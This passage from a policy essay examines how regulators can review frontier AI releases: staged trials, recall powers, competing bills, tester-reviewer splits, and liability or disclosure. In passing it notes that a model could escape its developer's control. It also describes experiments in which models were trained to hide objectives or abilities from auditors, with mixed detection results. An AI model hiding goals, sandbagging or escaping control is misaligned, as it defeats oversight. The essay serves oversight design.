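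The earlier model shows when a trial release is worthwhile. With 80% of systems safe and L at 10, a reviewer without further evidence refuses everything and gains nothing. Suppose a trial release carries 5% of the benefits and 5% of the harm, so that it loses 0.06 on average. If monitoring during the trial catches 70% of unsafe systems and never flags a safe one, the odds that a surviving system is safe rise from 4 to about 13. This is above L, so the reviewer can approve the system for everyone, and the whole procedure gains 0.13 per application. If monitoring catches only half of the unsafe systems, the odds rise only to 8, so the reviewer still has to refuse and the loss from the trial is not recovered.

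The calculation holds only if a small release does a small share of the harm. That is a reasonable assumption for bad medical advice, which does harm in proportion to the number of people who receive it. It is wrong for a model that could escape its developer's control, since it needs to escape only once, and for a model whose weights thieves can copy or that gives decisive help to one attacker among the first thousand users.

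Monitoring is also better at finding frequent harms than rare ones. If 100,000 people use a model without a serious incident, we can be 95% confident that such incidents affect fewer than about one in 33,000 users. At that rate, a release to 100 million similar users would produce about 3,000 incidents. The first users may also be unusually well behaved, since companies choose partners they trust.

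Recalling a model requires both the legal power and a practical way to do it. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model completely or only for certain users, purposes or channels. An order would normally also cover modified copies and later models trained largely on the model's outputs. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can comply in minutes, but no order can retrieve weights that have been published. A reviewer should therefore treat publishing the weights as a separate and final stage.

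Staged approval also tempts reviewers to leave a product on the market, because withdrawing it angers customers who would never have noticed a refusal. Drug companies have made slow progress on follow-up studies, which suggests that applicants delay when the evidence is due after approval. Making each stage expire unless the reviewer renews it puts the burden of proof back on the applicant.

### Reasons, standards and appeals

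Many critics of the June restrictions objected to how the government had acted, whatever they thought of the danger. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* quotes two of them, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who feared that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of export controls would make companies delay new models. The libertarian Cato Institute complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. It wanted the government to publish its reasons, open them to outside criticism and provide a way to appeal.

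Writing down reasons doesn't give a reviewer new knowledge, but it may help them use what they already know. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their judgements. People who knew before deciding that they would have to do this, but didn't know what their audience wanted to hear, generally thought more carefully and noticed more of the evidence. Those who knew the audience's opinion tended to adopt it. A Commerce Secretary writing for a President whose views are public is probably inclined to adopt those views, while one who expects a sceptical judge to read the reasons may weigh the evidence more carefully.

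The two main proposals in Congress handle this very differently. One is a confidential draft that Anthropic had been circulating, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe its contents.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
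|---|---|---|
| Who decides to block a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| What they must find | An imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary judgement is enough for up to 45 days | A foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe |
| Role of technical staff or evaluators | The Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule them | The court owes no deference to the department or the evaluators |
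| Who may evaluate the largest developers | Licensed verifiers | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who can tighten the standards | The Under Secretary, by regulation | Congress |

Under the House bill, an order must describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the order, and anything the developer could do to fix the problem. Anthropic received none of this in writing in June. The Secretary must normally let the developer respond before issuing the order, or explain in writing why there was no time. At a later hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the evidence and prove that it is adequate.

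But most of these protections take effect slowly. If the bill had been law in June, the Secretary could have issued a provisional order that Friday without any technical assessment. Anthropic would have had ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary another 30 to decide it. In the meantime, courts could have reviewed the order only on constitutional grounds. The actual controls lasted 18 days, so the dispute could have begun and ended before the stronger safeguards applied. Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days, and the public would have seen a written explanation when the Secretary lifted it. A final order requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so the Secretary can avoid the requirement by not publishing any.

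The bill also doesn't make clear whether Anthropic's main argument would have counted. A model's help with a weapon is a catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available", which seems to favour a company that can point to rival models with the same ability. Another clause excludes information available elsewhere, but only if people can find it without a general-purpose AI model.

The emergency power would cover only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has disclosed that most of the company's 2026 Claude models fell below it. The clause that makes this procedure the only legal way to shut down a model covers the same models, so officials could presumably still use export controls against those below the threshold.

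Anthropic's draft replaces one lay reviewer with another, since a judge probably knows no more about jailbreaks than a Commerce Secretary does. However, a judge hears both sides, has to give reasons and isn't negotiating with the company about anything else. These are advantages over what happened in June, but review would be slower, and the government would have to prove its case before it could stop a model.

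Hashim also reports that the court must consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the court is not required to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. A judge would already have found an imminent risk of catastrophe, so the omission may matter less than Calvin suggests, but it makes an order harder to justify in a close case. The lack of any power to set standards is more serious. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) predicts that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits, which is close to what Gujarat's auditors did.

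Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of its draft that overrides state laws. The House bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any law would also need to survive a possible veto from an administration that wants light regulation.

### Splitting a release decision

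Some of the trouble in earlier cases came from asking one person to answer two questions. Lutnick's finding of "appropriate safeguards" covered both how well the safeguards worked and whether that was good enough. Testers are better placed to judge how well safeguards work, and an accountable official is better placed to decide whether that is good enough.

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public, but it might help unskilled people break into computer systems. Before any testing, the reviewer publishes a limit. The model may be released only if the testers can be 95% confident that it leads to no more than 15 additional successful break-ins per 100 attempts, compared with existing tools.

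The testers then recruit 200 volunteers and give half of them the new model and the other half the best tools already available. Of the 100 volunteers with the model, 31 succeed, compared with 24 of the others. The difference is 7 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 19. Since 19 is over the limit, the reviewer refuses a general release, allows a small one to vetted partners and asks for a larger test. With 500 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the range narrows to 1 to 13, and the reviewer approves the general release.

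| What the testers sign | What the reviewer signs |
|---|---|
| The model adds about 7 successes per 100 attempts, and probably between 1 and 13 | Up to 15 is acceptable, given what the model offers to everyone else |
| We had full access to the model and its safeguards, and chose the tasks ourselves | I relied on this finding and didn't change it |
| We did not test for hidden objectives and can't say whether the model has any | I am approving the model without that evidence, for the reasons below |
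| The finding lapses if the developer changes the model or its safeguards | The approval lapses with it |

The third row matters most. Without it, a reviewer can treat the testers' silence as reassurance, and the testers can assume that somebody else dealt with the question. The row requires an official who approves a model despite a gap in the evidence to say so under their own name. The reviewer also can't blame the testers for the limit of 15, and the testers can't quietly decide how much crime the public should accept.

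The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar split, in which outside centres assess a model and government agencies make the final decision. It objects to the June executive order because the NSA director both sets the standard for a "covered" model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

The division is less clean than it looks in the table. In a 1953 paper, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because deciding whether evidence is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The testers in the example follow Jeffrey's advice by reporting a range, but they still had to choose which break-ins to simulate, how skilled the volunteers should be and when to stop looking for a jailbreak.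 If they pick easy targets, the existing tools will do well and the new model will seem to add little. The reviewer should see these choices listed, and an opposing team could challenge them.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two roles. It defines acceptable protection as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and it has the licensed verifier judge whether a developer has achieved this. Engineers working for a company that the developer pays would therefore weigh benefits such as a cure for a disease against the chance of a disaster. Congress or the Under Secretary could set the limit instead, and the verifier would only measure whether the developer meets it.

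### Who judges the experts?

Every remedy so far relies partly on people the reviewer has to trust, so it may only move the reviewer's ignorance to a place where fewer people will notice it. A Secretary who can't tell whether a model is safe may also be unable to tell whether the testers are any good. An auditor of auditors is one more body to assess, and Goldman's tests for choosing between experts take some expertise to apply. Official recognition can be worthless too, since the government once registered an ethics board that GAO had made up.

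The objection holds for remedies that only add layers, but not for checks whose results a layperson can read directly. In Gujarat, the people in charge could compare an auditor's number with a second reading without understanding pollution chemistry. Similarly, the reviewer of an AI model can give the testers systems with known faults and count how many they find.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game that year, in which one team trained some models to hide their abilities and another team tried, without reliable success, to distinguish them from ordinary weaker models.

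A lay reviewer can understand both results. The first suggests that testers need access to more than a chat window, and the second that a model's poor score may not mean much. Repeated games would give rough values for the pass rates that the worked model needs. Those values would still be too optimistic if natural faults are harder to find than planted ones, and the games can include only faults that someone has thought of. The regress therefore stops at a measured error rate only for known kinds of fault, and the reviewer still has to guess about unknown kinds.

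### Liability or disclosure instead of approval

Some critics would abolish the reviewer's veto. The Cato Institute calls approval on the FDA's model "deeply flawed" for fast-moving AI, and expects industry to capture the process and the government to use it to punish companies it dislikes. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favour early government access, accept that the 90-day review in an early version of the executive order would put a developer in a race at a real disadvantage. If reviewers mostly refuse blindly, defer or follow proxies that applicants can game, review may cause delay without making the public much safer.

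Making a developer pay for the harm it causes gives it a reason to use everything it knows, including facts that no reviewer would think to ask about. In 1984, Steven Shavell, an economist of law, argued that liability works better than regulation when the company knows much more about the risk than the regulator does. Liability works badly when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when victims can't show who caused it.

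Frontier AI meets the first condition but not the other two. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a one in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose at most its own value, so it expects to lose only $1 billion and will take too little care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed making companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, so that they pay for the larger risk while they still can. Courts would then have to estimate how likely the disaster was, so a lay reviewer would again have to answer a hard technical question.

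Insurance could help, because an insurer has a financial reason to hire good testers, and its premium indicates the risk in a form that a lay reviewer can understand. In comments that LawAI (2025) sent to California's expert group, Weil and Mackenzie Arnold describe insurance as a complement to clear liability, not a substitute for it. An insurer that expects courts to excuse the developer will charge little even if the model is dangerous. Insurers also base prices on past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe.

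Disclosure requires even less from the government. Developers publish their evidence, and customers, rivals and researchers look for mistakes. This has already been useful. METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic had written one and let METR read the internal version. But the report came out nine weeks after the model, and readers who find a fault can't stop a release.

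For ordinary harms, such as bad advice or buggy code, it may be enough to rely on lawsuits and fixes after release. A reviewer who delays the release then has to justify the delay by catching faults that courts would otherwise discover after tolerable harm. The case for a veto is much stronger when the harm can't be undone or compensated, although the reviewer's evidence is often weakest in those cases.
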